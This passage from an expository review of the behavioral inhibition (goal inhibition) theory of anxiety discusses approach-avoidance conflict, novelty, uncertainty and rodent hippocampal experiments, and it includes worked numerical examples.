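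Corr and McNaughton (2012), in *Neuroscience and Approach/Avoidance Personality Traits*, point out that under this rule a mild threat can make an animal approach more vigorously. If approach is 10, adding an avoidance of 2 lowers the net tendency to approach from 10 to 8 but raises arousal from 10 to 12. The rat becomes a little less likely to go, but if it does go, it may run faster. This could be why Amsel and Roussel's rats ran faster after an empty goal box, if disappointment adds to arousal as threat does.

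Corr and McNaughton also describe an attempt to measure the subtraction in people. In a 2011 experiment by Hall and colleagues, participants moved a mouse to a target to gain money, with an equal chance of losing some. They knew the possible gain and loss, which stayed fixed within each block of trials. In a second phase, a response could prevent a loss but might also prevent a gain. Averaged over the two phases, the participants' speed closely followed this equation:

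speed = *k* × (*Aa* − *Rr*) / (*Aa* + *Rr*)

Here *a* is the total value that attracts the person to the response and *r* is the total value that repels them. *A* and *R* are the person's sensitivities to attraction and repulsion, and *k* is the maximum speed. The equation accounted for 98% of the variation in the averaged speeds and, on average, 89% of the variation in each participant's speeds. Attraction always had the stronger effect, between 1.7 and 5.4 times that of repulsion.

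This experiment supports subtraction but not all of Gray and Smith's rule. In the equation, any increase in *r* lowers the speed, so a mild threat can never invigorate approach. Corr and McNaughton also think the amounts of money were too small to cause much conflict. The good fit therefore shows that two opposing tendencies can explain people's behavior without the behavioral inhibition system when little is at stake.

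The system should become active only when the two tendencies are both strong and closely balanced, which Gray and Smith describe as a large sum and a small difference. A threshold on the sum alone would not be enough. An approach of 14 and an avoidance of 3 add up to 17, more than the agitated rat's 15.5, yet the animal has an obvious course of action. McNaughton and Gray describe summed input passing a threshold, so their account also needs the condition that the goals really compete, which they state only in words.

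When approach and avoidance tendencies are unequal, avoidance can still reduce approach by subtraction. Corr and McNaughton report that anxiolytics do not affect this reduction. They also cite evidence that hippocampal damage does not affect conflicts in which both motives are weak. An animal that slows down or does less may therefore not be showing behavioral inhibition as the theory defines it.

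### How behavior stops

When approach and avoidance are balanced, the animal's net tendency is close to zero, which partly stops it from moving. The behavioral inhibition system also suppresses both approach and avoidance, and risk assessment takes their place. Suppressing avoidance keeps a rat from fleeing and giving up food before it finds out whether the threat is real.

McNaughton and Gray suggest a route by which one signal could both stop the animal and sharpen its senses. The route runs from the subiculum, an output region of the hippocampus, to the nucleus accumbens, a structure deep in the front of the brain that helps turn motivation into action. The signal could interrupt the current motor program there. A further pathway leads from the accumbens to the reticular nucleus of the thalamus, a layer of cells that inhibits sensory signals on their way to the cortex. Activity in this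 pathway should reduce that inhibition, so sights, sounds and smells would have a stronger effect just as the animal stops moving.

The connections from the accumbens onward exist, but that doesn't prove they work this way during conflict. McNaughton and Gray say only that the two effects are "perhaps" achieved together.

An animal can halt without losing its plan. The appendix on the prefrontal cortex describes how the brain can hold back a motor program by inhibiting it and release it by removing the inhibition. Two separate inputs may inhibit the same program, and then both must stop before the movement can occur. The appendix applies this principle to eye movements, but it would also explain how a rat can stop on its way to food and later continue without relearning the route.

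### A worked example

The numbers in this example are only illustrative, since the theory does not specify any. Suppose a hungry rat reaches the edge of an open area that contains food, but it once met a cat there. Its approach tendency is 8 and its avoidance tendency is 7.5. It acts only when one tendency exceeds the other by at least 2. Each cycle of the loop multiplies avoidance by 1.1 and leaves approach unchanged.

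| Cycle | Approach | Avoidance | Net tendency | Arousal | What the rat does |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 8 | 7.50 | 0.50 | 15.50 | Stops |
| 1 | 8 | 8.25 | −0.25 | 16.25 | Waits |
| 2 | 8 | 9.08 | −1.08 | 17.08 | Waits |
| 3 | 8 | 9.98 | −1.98 | 17.98 | Waits |
| 4 | 8 | 10.98 | −2.98 | 18.98 | Withdraws |

The rat learns nothing new about the cat before it withdraws on the fourth cycle, but the same memory carries more weight each time. This negative bias explains why the system tends to settle conflicts in favor of caution. Arousal also rises with each cycle, so the rat is more agitated when it leaves than when it stopped.

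McNaughton and Gray propose that while the loop keeps failing to settle the conflict, the system also sends a signal that engages exploration. Suppose that after the third cycle the rat stretches forward, sniffs and looks around, but finds no trace of a cat. Its avoidance drops from 9.98 to 3, which leaves a net tendency of 5, so it goes to the food. If it had smelled a cat nearby, avoidance would have risen and the rat would have fled. Exploration can therefore shift the outcome toward either goal, whereas negative bias works only against the goal with more harm attached to it.

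A rat that starts with an approach tendency of 10 and an avoidance tendency of 3 never triggers the system. Approach exceeds avoidance by 7, so the rat walks to the food. The threat reduces its net tendency to approach from 10 to 7 by simple subtraction, without the system's involvement, so an anxiolytic should make no difference.

The two levers work in a similar way. Suppose each attracts the rat with a strength of 10, but the left lever has drawbacks worth 1 and the right lever has drawbacks worth 0.5. The right lever starts with a lead of 0.5. If each cycle multiplies both sets of drawbacks by 1.1, the lead reaches 2.09 on the fifteenth cycle, and the rat presses the right lever. If the drawbacks were exactly equal, the lead would stay at zero however often the loop repeated, and the rat would need new information or some random variation to choose.

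### What the example has to invent

The theory specifies the order of the steps, the direction of the bias and where the output goes. It doesn't specify how strong or how closely matched the goals must be, how much weight each cycle adds, how large a lead the animal needs, or how many failed cycles come before exploration. Anyone who builds a computer model of the theory has to choose these values.

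The choices affect what the rat does as well as when it does it. If the rat acted on any lead, however small, it would go straight to the food without negative bias, because 8 is more than 7.5. With the bias, it would withdraw after one cycle. A drug that blocked the bias would therefore turn withdrawal into approach, much as anxiolytics weaken passive avoidance in experiments. With a required lead of 2, the same drug would leave the rat stuck, because approach would lead by only 0.5. A weaker drug that reduced the multiplier from 1.1 to 1.02 would only delay withdrawal until the fifteenth cycle. To reproduce the experimental results, the version with a required lead of 2 would need another rule, such as a required lead that shrinks over time.

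Timing is also a problem. If each cycle of the loop takes one theta wave, at 4 to 12 waves a second, the rat in the table would decide within about a second. But Eid and colleagues' rats took a median of 256 seconds to reach the cocaine box, long enough for at least 1,000 theta waves. Either each cycle adds far less than 10% to avoidance, or the rat's movements and discoveries keep changing the balance. The second explanation is plausible because stepping back weakens a rat's avoidance, as in Miller's alley. But the verbal theory doesn't quantify either process's contribution.

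The theory can currently predict that a drug or lesion will make an animal less cautious in a conflict, but not how many seconds a particular animal will hesitate.

### Effects that outlast the conflict

Negative bias also changes what the animal remembers. McNaughton and Gray propose that the output of the hippocampus strengthens negative associations, including ones that are still forming, so the animal is more cautious the next time it meets the same situation. They also suggest that the search for a solution can continue without outward behavior, particularly during sleep. They compare this internal exploration to rumination in people.

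Shadli and colleagues use the lasting effect to explain some anxiety disorders. If the bias is too strong, a person accumulates too many negative memories. An anxiolytic would stop the bias from adding to them, and the existing ones would then gradually weaken.

This would help explain why the drugs take time to work. Shadli and colleagues quote a passage from the 2024 edition saying that the newer anxiolytics need at least ten days to relieve anxiety. Benzodiazepines seem to work at once, but they take just as long on the Hamilton Anxiety Rating Scale, a standard clinical measure. The 2024 edition attributes their immediate effect to euphoria and muscle relaxation, which fade as the patient develops tolerance, while a slower effect on anxiety remains. The delay is only weak evidence for the idea of fading memories, because the brain's receptors could also take days to adjust to the drug.

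### The prefrontal cortex and a new name

The 2000 edition treated the prefrontal cortex largely as the top of a hierarchy for controlling action. In the appendix, this hierarchy starts at the bottom with the primary motor cortex, which controls movements of particular body parts. The next level prepares movements, the one above it directs attention and gaze, and a further level holds information in working memory. According to the appendix, this scheme should be treated with caution because it relied heavily on anatomy. Researchers had recorded single cells in only a few of the areas, and the available lesions crossed the boundaries between areas.

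In the 2024 edition, McNaughton and Gray connect the prefrontal cortex more closely with the hippocampus. As Shadli and colleagues describe the updated theory, the prefrontal cortex encodes goals and the hippocampus repeatedly adjusts them. Anxiolytics act on areas such as the supramammillary nucleus, a small region below the hippocampus that helps set the frequency of theta. The change in theta alters how the hippocampus adjusts the goals.

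In this version, frontal areas and the hippocampus belong to the same loop, so frontal activity during anxiety is no longer a reason to doubt the role of the hippocampus. This version also fits McNaughton's (2020) broader view, in *Personality neuroscience and psychopathology*, that emotional control runs through essentially continuous hierarchies from the midbrain to the prefrontal cortex.

The hippocampus sends its output to whichever areas supplied the competing goals, so the destination can change from task to task. This follows from the loop, but it makes the theory harder to test. If researchers find conflict-related activity in an unexpected part of the frontal cortex, they can reconcile it with the theory by assuming that the goals were encoded there. A stronger test would be to identify, before the conflict begins, which areas encode the goals, and then predict where the signal will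 arrive. Shadli and colleagues acknowledge that their account of how the circuits vary is still speculative.

McNaughton now also calls the behavioral inhibition system the goal inhibition system. Shadli and colleagues say the new name is meant to avoid confusion with some of the constructs that personality scales measure. For example, Carver and White's widely used 1994 questionnaire has a scale called BIS, but it does not directly measure the brain system.

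The new name also describes the proposed function more accurately, because the system suppresses goals and not just movements. Shadli and colleagues describe goal inhibition as a slow outer layer around two faster ways of stopping. The fastest cuts off a movement that is already under way, and a somewhat slower one cancels an action. Someone reaching for a cake might stop because the plate is about to fall, which needs only the faster circuits. If they stop because they want the cake but are also trying to lose weight, the conflict is between goals.

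How the hippocampus reaches these stopping circuits is uncertain. The right inferior frontal gyrus, an area on the outer surface of the frontal lobe that is important for stopping, receives no direct input from the hippocampus. Shadli and colleagues therefore expected to find a relay area farther forward, but their scalp recordings did not clearly identify one.

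## Does novelty trigger inhibition by itself, or only when it creates conflict?

A rat on its way to food may find an unfamiliar object in a place it knows well. Under Gray's 1982 theory, the object activates the behavioral inhibition system simply because it doesn't match what the rat expected. Under the 2000 revision, the object does so only if it creates a conflict, for instance by making the rat both curious and afraid. The rat may stop under either theory, so its stopping doesn't show which one is right.

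The 2000 text keeps novelty in the theory but limits its role. *The behavioural profile of anxiolytic drugs* lists "novel stimuli of certain kinds" as potentially threatening, alongside signals of punishment and of missing reward. It explains that animals approach new things to explore them, but "avoid novel situations if the intensity of novelty is too great". As the animal gets used to something, the balance shifts from avoidance to approach, and finally the animal loses interest. If so, approach and avoidance should be closest in strength partway through this process, and the revised system should be most active then, not when the animal first encounters the new thing.

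Uncertainty is a third possible trigger, alongside novelty and conflict. Espinoza Oyarce, Burns and colleagues (2021), in *Bridging Classical and Revised Reinforcement Sensitivity Theory Research*, describe the original system as inhibiting behavior in novel, uncertain or dangerous conditions. These conditions often occur together in nature, but an experimenter can partly separate them.

### What each account predicts

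| Situation | Novelty is a trigger (1982) | Conflict is the trigger (2000) | Uncertainty about outcomes is the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar food and familiar shock in the same place | Inhibition, because of the shock | Inhibition | Little inhibition |
| New, harmless object, with no competing goal | Inhibition | No inhibition | Inhibition until the animal knows what the object does |
| New object that might be dangerous | Inhibition | Inhibition if the object also attracts the animal or blocks another goal | Inhibition |

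Anxiolytics should reduce inhibition wherever the system is active, so each prediction about behavior is also a prediction about drugs.

The first row tests the uncertainty account but doesn't separate the two versions of Gray's theory, because the 1982 system also responds to signals of punishment. The second row does separate them, but most experiments on novelty belong in the third row, where all three accounts can predict the same behavior.

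### Conflict after long training

Familiar conflict inhibits behavior, and anxiolytics still reduce the inhibition. In conditioned suppression, a rat presses a lever for food, and from time to time a signal comes on and the rat receives shocks whether or not it presses. It learns to press less during the signal. *The behavioural profile of anxiolytic drugs* reports that the benzodiazepine chlordiazepoxide weakened this suppression even after lengthy extra training. In this 1985 work, McNaughton raised the dose gradually to make sure the effect was not just disruption from a sudden change in the rat's state.

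The same precaution gave a different result in successive discrimination, where one stimulus means that pressing brings food and another means that it doesn't. Once rats had learned the task well, gradually increasing doses of chlordiazepoxide had no effect. Gray and McNaughton argue that a well-trained rat has stopped pressing during the second stimulus, so it is rarely disappointed and holds back out of habit. In conditioned suppression the shocks keep coming, so the conflict persists however long the training lasts.

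Both tasks were thoroughly familiar, but the drug affected only the one in which the conflict continued. This is good evidence that inhibition doesn't require novelty, although Gray and McNaughton supplied the explanation after seeing the results. It is weaker evidence that inhibition doesn't require uncertainty, because a rat can know a signal well and still not know exactly when the next shock will come.

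### Eating in an unfamiliar place

Hungry animals are slower to eat in an unfamiliar place, an effect called novelty-suppressed feeding. Benzodiazepines and other older anxiolytics reduce it. A single dose of buspirone or a related drug apparently does not, but in 1989 Bodnoff and colleagues found that repeated treatment did. Similarly, these drugs take ten days or more to relieve anxiety in patients.

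Appetite complicates this result, as it does in the Vogel test. But single doses of buspirone and its relatives, which increase food intake much as benzodiazepines do, failed to restore eating in the unfamiliar place. Increased appetite may therefore not be enough to overcome the suppression.

Even without this complication, the test wouldn't isolate the effect of novelty, because the food attracts the animal while the unfamiliar surroundings may be dangerous, and that creates conflict. Varying hunger would make the test more informative. If novelty triggers the system directly, an unfamiliar cage should activate it as much in a well-fed animal as in a hungry one. If conflict is the trigger, activation should peak when hunger and wariness are about equally strong.

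The amount of threat matters. Rats in an open arena often rear, or stand on their hind legs to look around. McNaughton found that an anxiolytic reduced rearing in a mild version of this test but increased it in a stressful one. According to the Blanchards' work, rearing is most common at intermediate levels of threat, so a drug that makes a place seem less threatening could increase or reduce rearing. Novelty alone doesn't explain why the same kind of drug had opposite effects in the two arenas.

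### New things in familiar places

A better way to study novelty is to change one thing and leave the rest familiar. Hughes did this in the 1970s by putting rats in one half of a two-compartment box, removing them, injecting them with chlordiazepoxide or a placebo, and returning them with both halves open. The drug reduced entries into the new half, although it made the rats move more overall.

Ison and colleagues found something similar in 1966. They put rats in the stem of a T-shaped maze, where the rats could see one black arm and one white arm through glass. After three minutes they took each rat out, changed one arm to match the other's color, and let the rat choose an arm. Normal rats entered the changed arm about 75% of the time, but rats on amobarbital chose at random.

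These results are awkward for a simple conflict account. If novelty both attracts and repels, and the drug weakens only the repulsion, drugged rats should visit the new place more often. They visited it less. Gray and McNaughton suggest two possible reasons:

- the drugs make it harder for the animal to detect that something is new
- entering the new place is a form of risk assessment, which the drugs reduce

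The first explanation is closer to the 1982 theory, in which the system itself detects the mismatch. The second preserves the conflict account but requires interpreting an ordinary visit as a sign of caution. Recording posture could test this interpretation. Rats adopt a low, stretched posture when approach and avoidance are balanced, and anxiolytics greatly reduce it. The second explanation would be more convincing if normal rats entered the changed arm in that posture.

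In 1967, McGonigle and colleagues tested how amobarbital affects what rats learn about something new. They trained rats to choose between black and white, rewarding half of the correct choices. Then they added horizontal and vertical stripes that also marked the correct choice, and gave some of the rats amobarbital during this stage. Finally, they tested all the rats without the drug, with only the stripes as a cue. The control rats chose correctly on 80% of trials, while the rats that had received the drug had learned nothing about the stripes.

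This experiment is the best of the older evidence that anxiolytics impair the response to novelty itself, because stripes are not an obvious threat. But half the correct choices brought no food, and missing reward is a source of conflict in the revised theory. Gray and McNaughton acknowledge that the reward schedule may have mattered as much as the novelty. Repeating the experiment with food after every correct choice would remove this problem.

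### Mice that meet a new object

Video tracking now lets researchers measure an animal's caution as well as its choices. In *Striatal dopamine explains novelty-induced behavioral dynamics and individual variability in threat prediction*, Akiti, Tsutsui-Kimura and colleagues (2022) placed a new object in an open arena that 26 mice already knew. In the first ten minutes, every mouse approached the object with its nose forward and its tail kept behind. Some mice later relaxed and let their tails come near the object, but others never did. These differences were stable, and the time a mouse spent near the object on the first day correlated at 0.87 with its time there on the second.

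The experiment also compared the effects of unfamiliar and unexpected objects. Nine mice met an object they had never seen, and nine others met an object they knew but did not expect to find in the arena. Both groups were cautious at first, keeping their tails behind them. The mice that knew their object soon relaxed, whereas the others stayed cautious for longer and spent less time near theirs.

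Surprise was therefore enough to produce some caution, even though the second group had already met the object without harm. This fits the 1982 comparator quite well, since the object did not match what the mice had learned to expect in the arena. The result doesn't rule out conflict, because a familiar object in the wrong place might still seem both interesting and suspicious to the mice. They also had no other task, so the experiment measured how carefully they approached the object, not whether novelty interrupted other behavior.

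Akiti and colleagues then destroyed the dopamine neurons that project to the tail of the striatum, the rear part of a large structure that helps select actions. They compared 17 mice with this damage to 17 that had a sham operation. All the mice still approached cautiously at first, but more of the mice without the dopamine input went on to expose their tails. A finer analysis of movement showed that these mice also made fewer cautious approaches and retreats. The input therefore seems to matter mostly, but not only, for what happens after the first inspection.

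### How harmless novelty can lead to avoidance

Akiti and colleagues explain the results with a learning model in which novelty doesn't directly cause lasting avoidance. A mouse starts with a guess about how dangerous the object is. Each harmless visit lowers this guess, but in the meantime the mouse also learns to expect danger as it approaches the object, so its wariness during the approach rises before it falls.

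A simplified version with invented numbers shows how. Let *T* be the initial guess about the threat at the object, which shrinks by 30% with each visit. The threat that the mouse expects nearby starts at zero, and on each visit it moves 30% of the way toward the current guess at the object. After *n* visits, the expected threat nearby is:

0.3 × *n* × 0.7ⁿ⁻¹ × *T*

Suppose a mouse stops visiting once this value exceeds 8.

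| Visits | Expected threat nearby, *T* = 10 | Expected threat nearby, *T* = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 | 6.0 |
| 2 | 4.2 | 8.4, and the mouse stops visiting |
| 3 | 4.4 | 8.4 |
| 4 | 4.1 | 8.4 |

The two mice meet the same harmless object and differ only in their first guess about it. The first mouse keeps returning, and its wariness fades through habituation, the weakening of a response when a stimulus is repeated without harm. The second stays away after two visits, so it never learns that the object is safe.

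The model attributes early caution to uncertainty and later avoidance to predicted threat. Even a mouse that expects little threat approaches carefully while its estimate of the threat is still unreliable, which explains why mice are briefly cautious toward a familiar object in an unexpected place.

The initial guess depends on how strongly the object stimulates the senses. Akiti and colleagues base this on earlier recordings, in which intense stimuli produced larger dopamine responses in the tail of the striatum. This makes the phrase "novel stimuli of certain kinds" more specific, because two equally unfamiliar objects should produce different amounts of avoidance if one is brighter or louder. But the experiment tests Gray's theory only indirectly, because it concerned dopamine and the striatum, not anxiolytics and the hippocampus.

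### Curiosity against caution

The same behavior also fits a model in which novelty involves conflict from the start. Shen and Dayan, in *Individual differences in tail risk sensitive exploration using Bayes-adaptive Markov decision processes* (2025), reanalyzed the movements of the 26 mice to explain why they approached the object at all and why they kept leaving and coming back.

In their model, the object might hold something useful, but a predator might notice the mouse while it investigates. The mouse perceives more danger the longer it stays. Curiosity draws the mouse to the object, declines while the mouse explores, and recovers while the mouse is away. A cautious approach yields less information than a confident one but gives the mouse a better chance of escape.

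Shen and Dayan classified 12 mice as brave, 5 as intermediate and 9 as timid. The timid mice never switched to confident approach. In the model, they expect so much danger that they leave before they can learn otherwise, and their curiosity fades before their fears could ease.

Of the nine mice that met a familiar object, eight behaved like brave mice and one like an intermediate mouse. These eight had lower fitted values for both expected danger and curiosity than brave mice that met an unfamiliar object. On this analysis, unfamiliarity makes an object both more attractive and more threatening, as the revised theory requires.

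This support is limited because Shen and Dayan built curiosity and danger into the model before fitting it. The fit shows that two opposing motives can explain the behavior, but it does not rule out other explanations. The model also has no separate inhibition system. In the model, caution is the best choice for a mouse with particular expectations, so the results support the idea that novelty creates conflict more than the idea that a dedicated system resolves it.

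The fits also couldn't show whether a mouse was timid because it expected danger or because it gave extra weight to bad outcomes. Different expectations of danger were enough to reproduce the full range from brave to timid. An anxiolytic that made a mouse bolder might be changing either its expectations or the weight it gives to bad outcomes.

In *Dopamine in the tail of the striatum facilitates avoidance in threat–reward conflicts*, Tsutsui-Kimura, Tian and colleagues (2025) created a more explicit conflict by confronting mice with a moving object while they pursued rewards. At first the mice failed to get the rewards. The dopamine input that discourages mice from engaging with new objects also promotes avoidance here. In Gray and McNaughton's terms, a signal that pushes an animal away from danger belongs more naturally to the fight-flight-freeze system than to the behavioral inhibition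 system, so this input could supply the avoidance side of the conflict without detecting the conflict itself.

### Novelty with nothing to fear

When a task offers rewards and no threat, novelty can encourage people to explore. In *Striatal Activity Underlies Novelty-Based Choice in Humans*, participants chose between stimuli, some of them new, to earn rewards. The model that best described their choices gave new stimuli a higher starting value than familiar ones. This bonus correlated with activity in the ventral striatum, a region involved in reward, and people who scored higher on novelty seeking showed more of this activity.

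This contradicts the idea that novelty always deters people, though participants may still have hesitated briefly before choosing an unfamiliar option. It also doesn't separate novelty from conflict, since they still had to choose between options that might each bring a reward. Measuring how long they took over new stimuli, with and without an anxiolytic, would test Gray's proposal more directly.

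Dopamine recordings in mice show that the brain can register that a stimulus is new before learning whether it is good or bad. Menegas, Babayan and colleagues (2017), in *Opposite initialization to novel cues in dopamine signaling*, found that dopamine activity in the tail of the striatum rose strongly when mice met a new cue, then declined by an amount that depended on what the cue predicted. Rewarding, unpleasant and neutral stimuli all increased this activity. Dopamine activity in the ventral striatum responded to new cues only after the mice had learned to associate them with reward.

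However, a neural response to novelty does not by itself show behavioral inhibition. The hippocampus, in particular, could well respond to a harmless new object while only in checking mode. To support the claim that novelty triggers inhibition directly, an experiment would have to show that output from the hippocampus interrupts what the animal is doing.

### Uncertainty as the common cause

McNaughton objects that Miller's rats already knew both the food and the shock. This is a good objection to the claim that anxiety requires an unfamiliar outcome, but a weaker one to the claim that it requires uncertainty of some kind, since a rat that has been shocked on only some runs can't know what will happen on the next one. In 2011, McNaughton listed the exact role of uncertainty as an open question and asked whether it is related to ambiguity aversion, people's dislike of gambles with unknown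 odds.

Uncertainty about where a danger lies also changes behavior. In 1970 the Blanchards gave female rats shocks through objects that were either easy or hard to tell apart from their surroundings. The rats quickly learned to avoid an obvious object but otherwise moved normally. When the source was hard to identify, they became generally inactive and were later slow to enter the chamber.

Gray and McNaughton explain this result through conflict. A rat that knows which object is dangerous can keep away from it, which the fight-flight-freeze system can manage alone. But if the rat can't identify the source of danger, any movement might take it closer. This explanation is reasonable, but the experimenters produced the conflict by making the source uncertain, so the result is just as compatible with an account based on uncertainty.

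A 1977 drug experiment by Waddington and Olley fits the idea that a clear escape route matters. They trained rats not to step down from a platform onto an electrified floor. They removed some rats right after the shock and left others on the floor until they climbed back to safety. The anxiolytic chlordiazepoxide made the first group more likely to step down again but had no effect on the second. The second group had learned to escape as well as to stay put, and anxiolytics usually don't affect active escape.

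### Measuring uncertainty about what to do

Conflict can itself be a form of uncertainty, about which action to take. In 2012 the psychologists Jacob Hirsh, Raymond Mar and Jordan Peterson proposed that anxiety tracks the entropy of competing actions and perceptions. Entropy measures how evenly probability is spread over a set of possibilities. If each possibility *i* has probability *p*ᵢ, the entropy in bits is:

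*H* = −Σ *p*ᵢ log₂ *p*ᵢ

For a choice between two actions:

- at 50/50, *H* = 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1 bit
- at 95/5, *H* ≈ 0.95 × 0.074 + 0.05 × 4.322 ≈ 0.29 bit

At the crossing in Miller's alley, a rat is about equally likely to go forward or back, so the entropy of its next action is 1 bit even if the rat knows exactly what is at the end. Far from the food, where it might go forward 95% of the time, the entropy is only 0.29 bit. McNaughton's objection concerns uncertainty about outcomes, so it doesn't apply to this version of the idea.

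Entropy can also explain caution toward novelty without assuming that the animal is afraid. In an unfamiliar place, an animal might take any of several actions, and four equally likely actions have an entropy of 2 bits. As the animal learns what the place contains, one action becomes more likely than the rest and the entropy falls.

But entropy doesn't measure how much is at stake. If the two options are evenly balanced, entropy is 1 bit both for a rat choosing between two crumbs and for a rat torn between approaching food and avoiding shock. Gray and Smith's rule distinguishes these cases because the sum of the two tendencies is small in the first and large in the second. To predict anxiety, a theory based on entropy would also need a measure of importance, which would bring it close to the revised theory's requirement that the goals be both strong and evenly matched.

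The entropy also depends on how a researcher divides up the options. If the rat has a 50% chance of retreating, a 25% chance of walking forward and a 25% chance of running forward, the entropy is 1.5 bits. If walking and running count as the same action, the entropy is 1 bit, even though the rat's conflict is the same.

### The childhood temperament with the same name

Developmental psychologists use "behavioral inhibition" to mean a temperament, not a brain system. Children with this temperament tend to become distressed in unfamiliar or unpredictable situations, and they have a higher risk of anxiety later. Wariness of novelty is part of how the temperament is defined, so finding it in these children is not evidence that novelty activates Gray's system.

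Barker, Buzzell and Fox (2019), in *Approach, avoidance, and the detection of conflict*, argue that an inhibited temperament involves conflict. They propose that inhibited children are unusually sensitive to both reward and threat. Such a child would want both to join a room full of unfamiliar children and to leave it, and this conflict would engage the brain's monitoring systems and raise arousal.

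This addition helps explain why inhibited children often stay and watch the others instead of leaving. Strong avoidance by itself should make a child withdraw, and weak approach motivation should make the child lose interest. A child with strong motives both to approach and to avoid might well stay at the edge of the group, watching and agitated.

Barker and colleagues drew their proposal from a review of existing research, so it still needs a direct test. A researcher could measure children's interest in reward and sensitivity to threat separately, then introduce the children to unfamiliar playmates. If conflict causes inhibition, children who score high on both should watch the longest, whereas children who are sensitive only to threat should move away.

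### Separating novelty from conflict

Experiments show that inhibition doesn't depend on novelty, since anxiolytics still weaken the restraint of rats that have long faced the same conflict. They also show that novelty doesn't always discourage approach, since people explore new options when a task offers rewards and no threat. It remains unclear whether the behavioral inhibition system causes the brief caution toward something surprising but harmless.

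An experimenter could test this by training rats to run to food past a small, dim light, then changing the light's color on some runs. The change should be so slight that the rats neither approach the light nor avoid it. A second group would make the same runs with a familiar warning of shock near the food. If the rats pause briefly at the new color and an anxiolytic shortens the pause, novelty can activate the system without any measurable conflict. If the drug affects only the rats that face the shock warning, that would support the revised theory.

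## Does the rodent brain process conflict in the hippocampus?

If the hippocampus processes conflict, disrupting it should change what a rat does when reward and threat coincide, but not when the rat meets either alone. A rat that becomes bolder in every dangerous place may have lost its fear, and one that approaches every reward faster may be hungrier. Gray and McNaughton couldn't apply this test strictly when they compared drugs and lesions, because the tasks differed in much more than the presence of conflict. Newer experiments come closer because they test the same rats in the same maze with a reward cue, a threat cue or both.

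They also target much smaller parts of the hippocampus. In rodents, the dorsal end contributes mostly to spatial memory and the ventral end more to emotion. Both ends contain the subfields CA3 and CA1, and CA3 sends signals to CA1.

### Cues for sugar and shock

Rutsuko Ito's group at the University of Toronto teaches rats that one pattern of bars in a maze arm signals sugar, another signals a mild foot shock and a third signals nothing. The group then puts the sugar and shock cues together in one arm and the neutral cue in another, and lets the rat explore without sugar or shock. Normal rats divide their time about equally between the two arms, so a shift toward either one is easy to see.

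Lesions that include the ventral hippocampus make rats approach the combined cue more, as the theory predicts. But in *Ventral hippocampal CA1 and CA3 differentially mediate learned approach-avoidance conflict processing*, Schumacher, Villaruel and colleagues found that temporarily inactivating ventral CA3 made rats prefer the combined cue, while inactivating ventral CA1 made them avoid it. Inactivating the same subfields in the dorsal hippocampus did not change the rats' choices. Only the CA3 result fits a system that restrains approach. If CA3 influenced behavior only by exciting CA1, inactivating either should have had a similar effect, so CA3 probably also influences behavior by another route.

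One route by which CA3 may affect approach-avoidance conflict is its direct connection to the lateral septum, the outer part of the septum. Yeates, Leavitt and colleagues (2022), in *Parallel ventral hippocampus-lateral septum pathways differentially regulate approach-avoidance conflict*, weakened this connection in some male rats and CA1's connection to the septum in others. Patterson, Khan and colleagues (2025), in *Ventral hippocampus to nucleus accumbens shell circuit regulates approach decisions*, weakened CA1's connection to the shell (outer part) of the nucleus accumbens in rats of both sexes. Both teams used a virus to give neurons an artificial receptor, then infused a drug that acts on the receptor where the neurons' fibers end.

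| Connection weakened | Treated and control rats in the conflict test | Sugar and shock cues together | Either cue alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ventral CA3 to septum (Yeates and colleagues) | 11 and 10 | More time in the conflict arm, fewer retreats | No change |
| Ventral CA1 to septum (Yeates and colleagues) | 12 and 8 | More time in both the conflict and neutral arms, fewer retreats | Same preferences, but fewer retreats from the sugar arm |
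| Ventral CA1 to accumbens (Patterson and colleagues) | 17 and 17 | Less time in both arms, more hesitation and retreats | No change |

The result in the first row is the best evidence for the theory. With the connection from CA3 weakened, rats still preferred the sugar cue and avoided the shock cue, so they had not forgotten what the cues meant or stopped caring about sugar and shock. They also moved normally and explored a new arm of the maze as much as the controls did.

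Hunger doesn't explain the result either. Yeates and colleagues also put hungry rats in an unfamiliar room with a food pellet. The eight treated rats bit it sooner than the six controls, but the time from the first bite to steady eating was the same in both groups. In a familiar cage, both groups started eating equally soon and ate similar amounts. This version of novelty-suppressed feeding therefore avoids much of the appetite problem in the drug experiments.

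However, weakening either connection to the septum did not change behavior in the elevated plus maze, where animals also face a conflict between exploring and avoiding danger. This suggests that no single pathway handles every approach-avoidance conflict. Other outputs of the hippocampus may matter more in that maze.

### An output that favors approach

The result for the accumbens does not fit easily with McNaughton and Gray's suggestion that a signal from the subiculum to the accumbens halts behavior. If the neighboring connection from CA1 worked the same way, weakening it should have made rats hesitate less. Instead, the rats spent longer in the center of the maze and looked back and forth between the arms more often before entering one. The males were also slower to enter the conflict arm.

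This is stronger evidence for indecision than for avoidance of the combined cue. The treated rats spent less time than controls in the conflict arm relative to the neutral arm, but the difference was borderline (*p* = 0.05). A direct test of whether the treatment affected the two arms differently gave *p* = 0.067. Patterson and colleagues conclude that the connection favors approach when motives conflict. The finding doesn't rule out a stopping signal from the subiculum, but it shows that weakening one hippocampal output can increase checking, a form of risk assessment.

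The same rats explored an unfamiliar pattern of bars about as much as the controls did, but no longer preferred a caged, unfamiliar rat to an empty cage. Patterson and colleagues suggest that an unfamiliar rat, unlike new bars, is both attractive and threatening. The connection therefore seems to matter for responses to novelty only when the novelty brings conflict, though it might also have a special role in social behavior.

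### When objects carry the conflict

In McNaughton and Gray's account, the hippocampus doesn't need information about what the competing goals are, so the same mechanism should work whether a rat reacts to an object or to its surroundings. Dhawan, Pinter and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Male rodent perirhinal cortex, but not ventral hippocampus, inhibition induces approach bias*, using pairs of objects on a runway. Some pairs signaled sugar in a goal box at the end, and others signaled a shock there. They then combined an object from a sugar pair with one from a shock pair.

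The experimenters used optogenetics, which makes chosen neurons sensitive to light so that they can be switched on or off. Silencing ventral CA3 did not affect how rats handled conflict between objects. Silencing the perirhinal cortex, a region next to the hippocampus that helps to distinguish objects, made ten rats stay longer in the goal box and retreat from it less than twelve controls did. It had no effect in the maze with bar patterns.

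The rats had not simply failed to recognize the objects. In a separate group, the experimenters turned on the light only after the rats had explored the objects, and the effect was the same. Silencing the perirhinal cortex also made no difference when both objects signaled sugar or both signaled shock.

The effect was not entirely specific to conflict between sugar and shock. Rats also stayed longer in the goal box after meeting a sugar object or a shock object paired with a neutral one. The increase for the sugar-shock pair was about a third larger than for the sugar-neutral pair and more than twice as large as for the shock-neutral pair. Dhawan and colleagues call both neutral pairs low conflict, but a neutral object gives the rat little reason to approach a place where it expects a shock.

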